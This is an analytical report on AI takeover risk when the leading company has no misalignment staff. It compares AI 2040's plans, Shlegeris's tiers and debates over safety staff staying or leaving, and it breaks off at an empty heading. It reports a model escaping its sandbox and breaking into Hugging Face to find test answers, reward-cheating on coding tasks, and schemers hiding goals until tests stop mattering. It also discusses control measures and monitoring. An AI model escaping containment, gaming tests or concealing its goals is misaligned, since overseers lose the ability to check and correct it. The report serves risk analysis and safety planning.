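# The odds of surviving advanced AI when the leading company has no safety staff

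## What the tiered plans assume and what their odds measure

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers in this part of the field worry most about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Several of them expect systems capable of a takeover within a few years and have written plans for avoiding one. They can't know how seriously anyone will take the problem by then, so they have sorted the plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce the risk. A tier is one level of political will and the plan that suits it.

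In the lowest, no-safety-staff tier, nobody at the leading developer, the company with the most capable AI, works seriously on misalignment. Anything that makes a takeover less likely has to come from outsiders, including independent researchers, campaigners, governments and rival companies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, published a post on tiers like these in October 2025, but it was not available for this report, and none of the other sources found gives a number for exactly this tier. The closest estimates are for similar but mostly less bleak cases.

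### Why one plan is not enough

The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit, published the most detailed set of plans in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, the project's director, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare's podcast that Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*, has a central estimate of 2030.

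If either of them is roughly right, governments and companies will meet the danger with roughly the attitudes they have today. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that Larsen would like the last stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. But governments may not be willing to accept that delay, and a planner who writes only for a willing government has nothing to offer if there isn't one.

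The tiers also differ in the resources they give safety researchers. Eli Lifland, another member of the AI 2040 team, compared the plans in a supplement, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business consultant's guide to the scenario, reproduces the main figures. Safety work gets about a million researcher-years under the US–China deal and 200 under an all-out race. The gap in computing power is even wider, at 100 billion chip-years against 500,000, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. A research programme that needs the resources available under the deal is close to useless to somebody working in an all-out race. That person needs measures a small team could put in place within months, on a small budget and without much help from colleagues.

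In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who also works at Redwood Research, complains that much safety planning focuses on the comfortable scenarios in which a responsible company has a substantial lead and uses it well. He thinks low political will is pretty likely if powerful AI comes soon, at least at some of the competing companies, but that matters could be improved a lot even then. Together, these two judgements are the case for planning for the bad tiers, because if those tiers were hopeless, effort would be better spent on getting out of them.

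Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text of AI 2040, makes a separate argument in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) for writing plans that need more will than anyone now has. He cites the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change comes only in crises and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready, so a plan can be worth having even if most people would reject it today. Kokotajlo's version is more modest. He expects that people will muddle through if they succeed at all, and that they will do it better if they have thought through the options beforehand.

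### Four regimes and five plans

Shlegeris sorts the possibilities by how an AI company behaves. His most careful level is the "safety case" regime, named after the engineering term for a structured argument that a system is safe. A company in this regime takes precautions that would make the overall risk from AI minimal if every developer took them. He usually takes this to mean that the chance of the company's AI systems escaping in their first year of deployment must be under 1%, and under 5% even if a system is trying pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. He doubts that companies can hold themselves to this standard while competing.

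In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company wants to be careful but is in such a hurry that it implements its precautions badly or skips some. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the remaining regime, "existential war", the decision-makers are fighting an enemy, perhaps another country or other AI systems. They regard defeat as no better than an AI takeover, so they may run the risk even if they fully understand the danger.

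AI 2040 instead distinguishes five options for what a US president could do about the race with China around 2029. The table defines them as Kokotajlo did in the 80,000 Hours interview. The last column gives Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, of the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

| Plan | What happens | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| S, "shut it all down" | A deal with China halts frontier development | No figure |
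| A, verified slowdown | A deal with China, which each side can check, allows slow development under serious regulation | About 6 years |
| B, fight China | The US slows down somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI so as to stay ahead | 2 to 3 years |
| C, "burn the lead" | The race continues with guardrails modest enough that China does not overtake | About 1.1 years |
| D, "default" or "do nothing" | Companies race at full speed and put AI systems in charge of research, weapons and factories | About 1 year |

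The plans in the lower half depend on lead time, which is how far the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it could pause before the rival caught up. In Plan C, lead time limits how long safety measures can delay development. Kokotajlo thinks guardrails can delay it by a few months at most before China wins, so they can make only a little progress on the hard problems. Plan B uses sabotage to increase the lead time, and in Plan D nobody uses the lead time. Plans A and S get around the constraint by slowing the rival down too, so they work only if each country can check what the other is doing. In AI 2040's shorter scenarios for B, C and D, the talks with China break down because the US won't let China verify American compliance.

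The date of handoff, when a company lets AI systems manage further AI development, matters just as much. From then on, AI systems design their successors, and people become less and less likely to notice if something goes wrong with the goals that one generation passes to the next. In the Lawfare conversation, Kokotajlo spoke of systems that end up vastly different from the ones the company first handed off to. Under Plan D, handoff happens roughly as soon as the systems can do the work, while under Plan A it happens in 2040, after a pause of several years at roughly the level of top human experts. Handoff can also happen without an announcement or even a decision, if staff become too slow to follow what the systems are doing.

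Shlegeris's regimes and the AI 2040 plans partly overlap. A safety-case company fits most easily into Plan A, because a company under competitive pressure would struggle to take the precautions. Plan D could have either kind of rushed developer in the lead, because a president who does nothing leaves safety to whoever runs the leading company, and that person might devote all their spare time to it or have little interest in it.

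### Where a company without safety staff falls

Plan D is the worst of the five plans, but it is still better than the no-safety-staff tier. According to Hamamoto, Lifland defines it as companies racing at nearly maximum speed while giving a small share of their resources, at least 1%, to safety. Anything less counts as a worse case, "Plan E". The AI 2040 planners also picture a safety team inside the leading company under Plan D. The team may be unable to stop the company from training more capable systems, but it can do some research on them during the race.

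In Shlegeris's scheme, the tier with no safety staff is at the far end of the rushed unreasonable regime. It is worse than the case he describes in detail, where ten people inside a careless company still worry about misalignment.

However, Plan E's 1% line measures resources, while the no-safety-staff tier depends on what people work on. "Safety" at an AI company can mean stopping customers from getting help with bioweapons, or keeping a chatbot polite. A company might spend 3% of its budget on work like that and have nobody studying whether its systems pursue the wrong goals. Its budget would put it in Plan D, but for takeover risk it would belong in the no-safety-staff tier. Conversely, a company might have half a dozen serious people studying that question with far less than 1% of its resources, which would put it in Plan E but not in the tier. So an estimate for Plan E, if someone produced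 one, would still describe a different case from the tier, though a closer one than Plan D.

The definition also doesn't specify what other companies and governments are doing. Shlegeris distinguishes a single irresponsible leader from a situation where several companies have powerful AI at once and some are careless. A leader with no safety staff might have a careful rival two months behind it, or its rivals might all be careless too. The tier covers both cases, though the odds presumably differ a good deal between them. A government that forced the company to take misalignment seriously would move it out of the tier.

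All five members of the AI 2040 team who gave estimates think Plan D is the most likely path, with probabilities from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, describes Plan D in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) as the path the world was on before Mythos, an Anthropic model, and is mostly still on. Kokotajlo has seen some encouraging signs since publishing. He told Lawfare that a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. A leading company with nobody working on misalignment is a further step below Plan D, and the chance of that step could be small even if Plan D is close to certain.

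### Takeover, extinction and catastrophe

"Takeover", "doom", "extinction" and "catastrophe" refer to different events, though people who give odds on AI often use the words interchangeably. The differences are large enough to change the odds of survival.

In a takeover, AI systems gain control. They might then kill everyone, or they might leave people alive with no say over anything important. Extinction means that nobody is left. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview about an earlier scenario from the same team, treats "Would misaligned AI kill us?" as a separate question from takeover. "Catastrophe" is the loosest of the three terms. Kokotajlo listed five dangers for Lawfare: loss of control, concentration of power in a few hands, a third world war, the loss of jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. Only loss of control is a takeover in the sense used here. If a chief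 executive became dictator with the help of perfectly obedient AI, most people would call it a catastrophe, but it would involve no misalignment. Alexander also separates the outcomes, naming oligarchy and extinction as the two likely endings of an uncontrolled race.

Some of the published numbers are hard to compare for this reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. In Lifland's supplement, members of the same team put the chance of takeover under the same plan at 19% to 30%. If every takeover were a total catastrophe, the chance of total catastrophe should be at least as high as the chance of takeover. Either Kokotajlo had a narrower event in mind or one of the figures is imprecise, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

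Lifland is more careful and gives two probabilities for each plan. For Plan D he estimates a 25% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and a 10% chance of a great future. That leaves about a 15% chance that people keep control of their AI systems but the future still turns out less than great, whether through war, dictatorship or something milder.

Neither number is a chance of survival. To get one from the takeover estimate takes two more probabilities:

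P(survival) = P(no takeover) × P(survival if no takeover) + P(takeover) × P(survival if takeover)

Lifland's estimate for Plan D is a 75% chance of AI takeover and a 25% chance of no takeover. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if there is no takeover, a number invented for illustration. With the same takeover risk, the overall chance of survival is about 31% if people would survive one takeover in ten, 61% if they would survive half of all takeovers, and 91% if they would survive nine in ten. Subtracting the takeover risk from one gives 25%, which is close to the chance of survival only if AI systems in control would almost certainly kill everybody.

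The takeover estimates are rough, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. Under somewhat looser assumptions, the team members' own estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). They spent a year on the same document and presumably agree about what Plan D is, so it seems reasonable to expect at least as much disagreement about a tier that none of them has described in comparable detail.

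### What a tier's odds leave out

Each figure of this kind is the chance of some outcome given that the world is in a certain tier. Lifland also assumes that each plan starts in early 2029, and he takes the median over the better and worse ways of carrying it out. So his 75% takeover risk for Plan D is not quite residual risk, meaning the chance of takeover that remains after everything possible in a tier has been done. People who carried out the plan unusually well might face a lower risk.

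It is tempting but wrong to credit the whole difference in risk between two tiers to the feature they are named for. If forecasters put takeover risk at 32% when the leading company has safety staff and at 58% when it has none, safety staff may reduce the risk by far less than the difference of 26 percentage points.

An invented example produces exactly those figures. In it, some worlds are attentive, meaning that the government, the public and the industry watch AI closely, and the rest are inattentive. Safety staff reduce the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points in both kinds of world, but companies with safety staff are mostly in attentive worlds.

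| | Risk in attentive world | Risk in inattentive world | Share of such companies in attentive worlds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety staff | 20% | 60% | 70% | 32% |
| Without safety staff | 30% | 70% | 30% | 58% |

The overall risk with safety staff is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. Without them it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 58%. The staff account for only 10 of the 26 points of difference. The other 16 arise because companies without staff are in inattentive worlds 40 percentage points more often, and an inattentive world carries 40 points more risk with or without staff (0.4 × 40 = 16). Someone who persuaded a company without safety staff to hire a team, and changed nothing else, would lower its risk from 58% to 48% on average, not to 32%.

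Something similar is probably true of the real tier. If the leading developer has nobody working on misalignment, that is evidence about the conditions around it. Probably no regulator required such work, and no accident had scared the board or the customers into demanding it. Progress may also have been very fast, since Shlegeris expects political will this low mainly if powerful AI arrives soon. Each of these conditions would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, and hiring ten researchers wouldn't change any of them.

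The bias could also run the other way. Perhaps a company has no safety staff because its systems have behaved well for years and the problem has turned out to be easy, while a company with frightening systems hires many. Then the gap between the tiers would understate how useful the staff are. This seems less likely than the first story, because companies have strong commercial reasons to neglect the problem whether or not it is easy. But nobody has the data to rule it out, since no outcomes have been observed yet in any tier.

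Somebody deciding what to do needs the causal figure, which is how much their choice would change the risk. A researcher needs it to choose between a job at the careless company and one elsewhere, and a campaigner needs it to choose between lobbying the company and lobbying the legislature. In the invented example, making an inattentive world attentive lowers the risk by 40 points and staffing the company lowers it by 10, so the campaigner has the better target, though different inputs could reverse that.

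The example also favours the campaigner by simplifying: it assumes that how attentive the world is has been settled before the safety staff arrive. But one of the jobs Shlegeris gives those staff is to build concrete evidence of risk in order to increase political will. They can examine the company's newest systems, which most outsiders can't. If their findings are part of the reason a government started paying attention, they deserve credit for some of the 16 points too.

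## The view that a few safety staff inside the company matter most

The main case for such staff is Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, from January 2025. It imagines a company that pays lip service to the dangers of AI in general but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. The company may worry least about schemers, AI systems that behave well only to hide goals of their own. Ten of its employees are really concerned. Shlegeris concludes that having ten such employees is "much better than zero", and thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from the company if they were thoughtful about it.

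He puts no number on "substantially", so his claim can't be compared with the takeover estimates for Plan D. It still matters a great deal for the no-safety-staff tier. If he is right, a company with no safety staff is much more dangerous than one with a tiny safety team, and getting a few people hired there (or stopping the last few from leaving) could do more good than most things outsiders do. If ten people in that position would achieve almost nothing, losing them would make little difference, and the tier is about as bad as the one above it.

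### What ten people could do

Shlegeris gives the ten the same jobs as staff at a responsible developer. They can gather evidence of risk and add safeguards that make an AI system less likely to escape or cause some other big problem. They can also do alignment research to produce a model that people would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. This research bears directly on how well handoff goes.

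The ten have to do all this with very little influence. Shlegeris pictures the company as a "do-ocracy", where employees who want something done can mostly do it themselves. But the team is secure only while tolerating it is less trouble than firing it. Its safeguards therefore have to use little computing power ("compute"), because the team doesn't have much, and be easy to comply with, because colleagues will get rid of anything that makes their own work harder.

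The ten safety staff could still use very complicated methods, as long as the rest of the company hardly had to notice. Shlegeris says this has made him more enthusiastic about some research in AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is misaligned and tries to get around them. Many control methods, though not all, let a single team handle most of the complexity.

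He also told 80,000 Hours that five years earlier he had thought it would be really hard to solve misalignment in systems good enough to replace AI researchers. He now thinks researchers know of roughly 40 measures, none of them all that hard, that together would probably solve much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If adoption is the main obstacle, a small team could be valuable just by getting a few more of the 40 done.

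The value of having only five of the 40 measures depends on how they combine. Five are worth having if each blocks a different kind of accident, but they may do very little if a capable system can look for a route they don't block.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. The post warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way. In a careless company, perhaps nobody compares the options, and a safeguard that would barely reduce usefulness is never adopted because nobody proposes it. Ten safety staff could fix that even if the company were no more willing to sacrifice usefulness.

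### How much compute they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute. Several commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, thought that was too high. By headcount, ten people out of roughly 1,000 researchers would get 1%. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go above 1% argued that some of the team's requests would look reasonable for several reasons. Examples include monitoring how the company uses AI internally and training a model to give better forecasts and advice.

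Rohin, a commenter who drew on experience at Google, also started from 1% but lowered the estimate to perhaps 0.3%, because safety researchers need less compute than people who are making models more capable. The company also presumably considers safety work less useful than what its other researchers do, since otherwise they would already be doing it. Rohin thought even a well-chosen team would get more like 1% than 3%.

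Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its former superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The commenter says OpenAI later took the promise back. The 20% was a share of a fixed amount, and companies keep buying chips, so 3% of a company's current compute can eventually be more. Once a company has seven times as much compute, 3% of the new total is 21% of the old one. A company that doesn't care about misalignment seems unlikely to give that much.

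The tenfold gap between 3% and 0.3% matters less than it seems to, because Rohin thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. Which ten people are on the team probably matters more. Rohin expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a commenter defending the post agreed that at least some of the ten would need serious hustle and a political savvy that is unusual in the field. The claim that "ten is much better than zero" is therefore about ten rather exceptional people, and a careless company that hired ten ordinary safety researchers might get much less from them.

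### Whether the company would let them work

Rohin's biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anybody's workflow harder. Big companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed and said that engineers tend to get something barely working and then move on. Anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

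The reply was that Rohin was generalising too much from Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI systems used inside the company. Rohin allowed one exception, which was that the team could check records of internal AI use after the fact, since this would disturb relatively few people, and combine this with analyses the company wants for its own purposes. Someone else suggested safeguards that improve the product, for instance by catching jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules.

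These examples counter the claim that nothing is possible, but they also weaken the case for the ten. A company may well adopt a safeguard that pays for itself whether or not anyone there worries about misalignment, and it may refuse an expensive one even if ten employees push for it. The ten make a difference with measures that are cheap enough for the company to tolerate but that nobody else would bother to set up. The two sides disagree about how many useful measures fit that description, and neither offered a count.

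One commenter listed three ways in which the company could make even cheap measures very difficult:

- **Siloing.** Information stops flowing between teams. The ten can't inspect risky projects themselves and have to find someone on each project to do it for them.
- **A hiring ban.** The company decides that people who worry about misalignment keep causing problems, and stops hiring them.
- **A secret inner project.** AI automates so much of the work that a tiny trusted group can build superintelligence without telling the rest of the staff. Its leaders might fear leaks, or they might want to seize power.

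Rohin thought siloing can happen without anyone deciding on it, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. Rohin was willing to bet that most Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree.

The inner project is the most worrying item on the list. It becomes possible only once AI can do most of the research, which is also when handoff is near and a safety team would have the most to do. The company could still employ ten safety researchers, but if nobody working on its most dangerous system thought about misalignment, it would in practice be in the no-safety-staff tier.

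A very irresponsible developer might forbid the ten to publish the evidence they gather, or stop the research altogether, since the results could hurt its business. But it might also distrust evidence from anywhere else, and the commenter who raised both points didn't know how to reconcile them. Another commenter asked about whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. A further suggestion was to give up on making things go well if safeguards and alignment research both turn out to be too ambitious, and to look instead for ways to prevent the very worst failures.

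### Research done outside for use inside

During the dangerous period, Shlegeris expects far more concerned people outside the careless company than inside it. He wants them to make the ten more effective through exportable research, which is safety research done in one place so that another developer can adopt it. Suppose an independent group invents a better way to check AI systems' work for signs of sabotage. Before it reduces anyone's risk, several things have to happen:

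1. **Somebody does the research.** Outsiders can manage this without help from the leading developer, though they may have to test the method on weaker models than the ones that matter most.
2. **Somebody at the leading developer notices it.** Engineers there read papers too, so this might happen by luck. With no safety staff, it is nobody's job.
3. **Somebody adapts it.** The method has to fit the company's own code, models and ways of working, most of which outsiders can't see.
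4. **Somebody runs it.** That takes compute, permission and a person who will act on the results. A warning that nobody reads protects nobody.
5. **Somebody maintains it.** New models and new tools can make a safeguard useless without anyone realising, and a company in a hurry changes both all the time.

If the company has ten safety staff, outsiders can do nearly all the research and keep their methods simple so that they are easier to adapt. The ten can then spend their limited time getting the methods into use. Without any safety staff, good research will usually go unused because nobody at the company will notice or adapt it. Doubling the number of outside researchers doesn't help much in that case, because research was the one step already working.

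The company might adopt some outside safety research even without safety staff. If a method also makes the product better, the product team has a reason to use it. Outsiders could also package a method so completely that an ordinary engineer could install it in an afternoon, although that engineer would still have to want to. If the company later hires its first safety researcher in a panic after an accident, a ready-to-use method could save that person months. Exportable research therefore helps a company in the no-safety-staff tier mainly if the company leaves that tier before a takeover.

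Safety research can also fail to leave the company where it was done. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about working for leading AI companies, warns that an employee may be under a strict agreement not to take important alignment insights outside. A safety researcher at a rival company might therefore make the discovery that the leader needs and be unable to share it. Companies that want to share their research with others have to permit publication well before the research is urgently needed.

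### One careless leader or several careless companies

Shlegeris suggests that if one irresponsible company is clearly in the lead, the more responsible companies behind it should maybe prioritize research that the leader can adopt, even over reducing the risks from their own AI systems. The leader will probably be the first to have a system capable of a takeover, and a perfectly safe system at a company six months behind does little to prevent a takeover by the leader's system.

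The advice changes if several companies have powerful AI and only some are careless. Concerned staff at a careless company should focus on preventing it from causing a catastrophe. They should not try to use its AI for research that benefits everybody, because people at other companies can do that with similar systems. A responsible company has good reason both to do that research and to keep its own systems under control.

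Both pieces of advice get worse when the careless company has no safety staff. A responsible rival that is behind can still publish its research, but it has nobody at the leading company to hand it to. It may do better to help get even one competent person hired there, or to put its effort back into its own systems in case it catches up. When several companies are level, nobody does the job that Shlegeris assigns to the careless company's own staff. But the responsible companies have AI of similar strength that they can use to look for trouble and respond to it, so this situation seems less desperate than the first.

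But a company may not know which situation it is in. One commenter pointed out that a company can't easily be sure that a rival is far ahead, because some important information about capabilities stays private. The company could therefore hold back its safety research to protect a position it has already lost. The commenter proposed that companies find ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, perhaps along with enforceable promises to give way to the leader, but found it very hard to imagine any company giving way to a leader it considered irresponsible.

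### Whether concerned staff should stay

If the first few safety staff matter most, they should be very reluctant to leave. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. He says most of them found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. He made an exception for Anthropic because it already had many people who would try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more would add much less.

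In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave nearly the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He concedes that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he says the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company has to reach advanced AI first because only it would behave morally.

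Bengio wants people to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. The letter is partly a recruiting appeal, which is a reason for some caution, but people who leave would have somewhere to go.

Bengio and Shlegeris agree about more people than it first seems. A researcher who moves from a large safety team at Anthropic to LawZero follows Bengio's advice without going against Shlegeris's. They disagree when a careless company has only three concerned people left. Shlegeris would usually want all three to stay, while Bengio makes no exception for them. If everybody who prioritises safety followed Bengio's advice, every frontier company would lose its safety staff, so the leading company would be in the no-safety-staff tier whichever company it was.

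Bengio could reply, perhaps rightly, that a walkout on that scale would frighten governments into acting or deprive the companies of people they can't replace. Joe Benton described the opposite worry in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may be taking part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton still left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, partly out of a belief that the political will for restraint won't appear while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing.

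Other critics doubt that much is lost when safety staff leave. A commenter called Zac thought Shlegeris far overestimates the influence and resources of concerned staff at a careless company. Zac also said that the few safety people who had quit in protest hadn't thought staying was viable. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds substantially, even one who resists the company's "subtle and unsubtle incentives".

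The record of earlier departures doesn't settle this. Commenters disagreed about how many people had left OpenAI in protest, and one counted about six who criticised its attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in the departures but bad safety policies were not, and that many policies pushed by safety staff were mostly for show. The accounts of those who left and those who stayed are probably both skewed, because people who find they can change nothing are more likely to leave, and people who stay have a strong motive to believe they are useful.

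Shlegeris's advice seems better for the last few people at a careless company, because they can still resign next year, but if they resign now, they may find that the company no longer hires people with their concerns. The argument is weaker if the company has already cut them off from its important projects, or if they have noticed that they no longer object to things that would once have alarmed them.

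### How a company could end up with nobody

Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew attention to the possibility that worried staff might gradually leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

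David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained more about the company's culture than about any missing rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. But he thought the company was sprinting from launch to launch and needed the layers of backup and slow planning of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

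Neither case shows a company with almost no safety staff. Coxon worked on training models, so his departure didn't shrink Anthropic's safety staff. Robinson led transparency work, which is valuable but isn't the same as studying whether a model has the wrong goals. Benton's departure is a closer match, but Benton left behind colleagues who are terrified of what they are building. Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning and stayed in their jobs. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

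Resignations alone would also take a long time to empty a large team. If a team of 30 people working on misalignment lost a fifth of its members each year and the company replaced none, about ten would be left after five years (30 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 9.8). That is slow compared with forecasts of fully automated AI research by 2028 or 2030. But the number who take the problem seriously could fall faster than the headcount, because the most worried people may leave first.

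A company could end up with no safety staff much sooner by reassigning the team to customer-facing problems or by starting a secret project without it. Even if nothing changed at the companies that have safety staff now, a rival that never hired any could overtake them. In that case, persuading Hubinger or Marks to stay at Anthropic wouldn't put any safety staff inside the new leader.

Robinson's description suggests that a safety team can lose its influence in a way that an outsider counting safety staff would not see. The company may keep the team, and the team may keep writing its reports, while the time between launches shrinks until nobody can act on the reports.

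Coxon's resignation may have had more effect outside Anthropic than inside it. The company lost one researcher, who wasn't on its safety staff, but many people who had never thought about misalignment heard that someone had quit over it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, helped by company chiefs who were calling for a slowdown.

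## The view that outsiders should work to change political will

The AI Futures Project wants to turn public attention like this into political will. Shlegeris's ten employees would try to make a careless company less dangerous, whereas a campaign for regulation or for a deal with China is meant to stop that company from setting the pace of AI development. Outsiders can run such a campaign even if the leading developer has no safety staff, because the people they need to persuade are officials and voters.

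### Why a race would probably end in loss of control

Kokotajlo thinks companies that race to superintelligence will most likely lose control of their AI systems at some point. He told Lawfare that other people put the chance at only 10%, but that even 10% is pretty scary.

He particularly distrusts the idea that each generation of AI can align the next, because the first generation would have to be aligned and he says today's systems aren't. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sealed environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Kokotajlo pointed out to 80,000 Hours that AI systems had already done each part of this separately. The model seems to have been aiming only for a high score on a short test. He expects companies to give later systems much longer tasks, such as running a business for annual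 profit, and expects the failures to become more ambitious too.

Kokotajlo doubts that fixing each problem as it appears would work for a company racing its competitors, mainly because some failures are hidden. A system that understands its situation well might realise that its goals differ from the intended ones, and behave well until it no longer has to. Tests would then show nothing wrong, and the first failure anyone noticed could be irreversible.

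He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence. They may have to stop at several points to reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different architecture. Even short stops could add up to more than a few months.

Safety measures also slow development directly. A car with seat belts costs more than one without, and Kokotajlo thinks an aligned superintelligence is probably impossible to build at maximum speed for a similar reason. He points out, for example, that current models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can monitor, while a future design might reason in internal representations ("neuralese") that nobody can easily read. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company that kept to readable text would need more chips or more time to make up the difference.

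Another example is bad training data. Some of the coding exercises that companies train on have no legitimate solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies look for and remove these exercises, but cleaning the data thoroughly isn't their top priority in a race.

Kokotajlo finds the idea of doing all this in three months absurd, and isn't sure that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might manage it in a few years, but someone would first have to make them honest. He estimates that US companies are only about six months ahead of China. If he is right about the time needed, no company has enough lead time to solve the problem alone, however well it behaves, and governments will have to provide the extra time.

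Hidden failures are the hardest part of this argument to check, because counting the failures people have found doesn't show how common the hidden ones are. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In most of the games that start with a race, players give AI systems so much control that the systems could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten games started with the US and China already wanting something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. However, the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned, so the games are some evidence about how people behave in a race but almost none about how often AI systems end up with the wrong goals.

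### A deal is unlikely and would still be risky

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments carry out Plan A, or something like it, at roughly 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo describes these figures as quick guesses. He thinks a major deal with China and any significant slowdown are both unlikely, and that the plan's full research transparency is probably the least likely part.

He puts the risk of total catastrophe at 15% even under Plan A, so if the odds of a deal are 5% to 20%, the chance that a deal happens and avoids catastrophe is about 4% to 17% (5% × 85% ≈ 4% and 20% × 85% = 17%). A strategy that helps only if there is a deal therefore does nothing in at least 80% of futures.

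He thinks the most likely failure under Plan A is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe. He worries about this most in the first years, before regulators and scientists have had time to learn. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and the race starts again with far more chips. He guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. Because of this risk, Plan A has each country build its new data centres so that the other can destroy them.

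The odds of a deal can change quickly. Lawfare's host said that after the Hugging Face incident Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures.

The team hasn't published an estimate of the chance of a deal if the leading company has no safety staff. The chance is presumably lower in that case, since political will would already be weak.

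### What Plan C implies for a company without safety staff

A draft roadmap for the leading company in Plan C, the "burn the lead" option, assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, and that the company has a lead of one to twelve months. Even under these assumptions, its planners consider a misaligned takeover arguably the most likely outcome. They also expect companies to behave much less reasonably than it recommends.

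The planners don't apply this to the no-safety-staff tier, so the following is an inference. If takeover is the most likely outcome even when the leader is willing to stop for months and knows how to use the time, it should be at least as likely when the leader isn't willing to stop and employs nobody who would know how to use the time. This doesn't give a probability of takeover, and the "most likely outcome" could have a probability below 50% if the alternatives include several kinds of success and failure.

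The inference could fail in several ways. Misalignment may be easy to avoid. Careful and careless companies would then both be fairly safe, and the planners would be wrong about Plan C as well. A careless company might also have an alarming accident while its systems were still weak enough to stop. A government might then step in sooner than it would have if a responsible company were leading, and the world would no longer be in the tier.

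The AI 2040 team also disagrees about the baseline odds of takeover. Greenblatt estimated a 55% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, which is worse than Plan C. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't also think takeover is more likely than not under Plan C. They could still think that losing the safety staff lowers the odds of avoiding takeover, but those odds would start out much higher.

### What outsiders could push for

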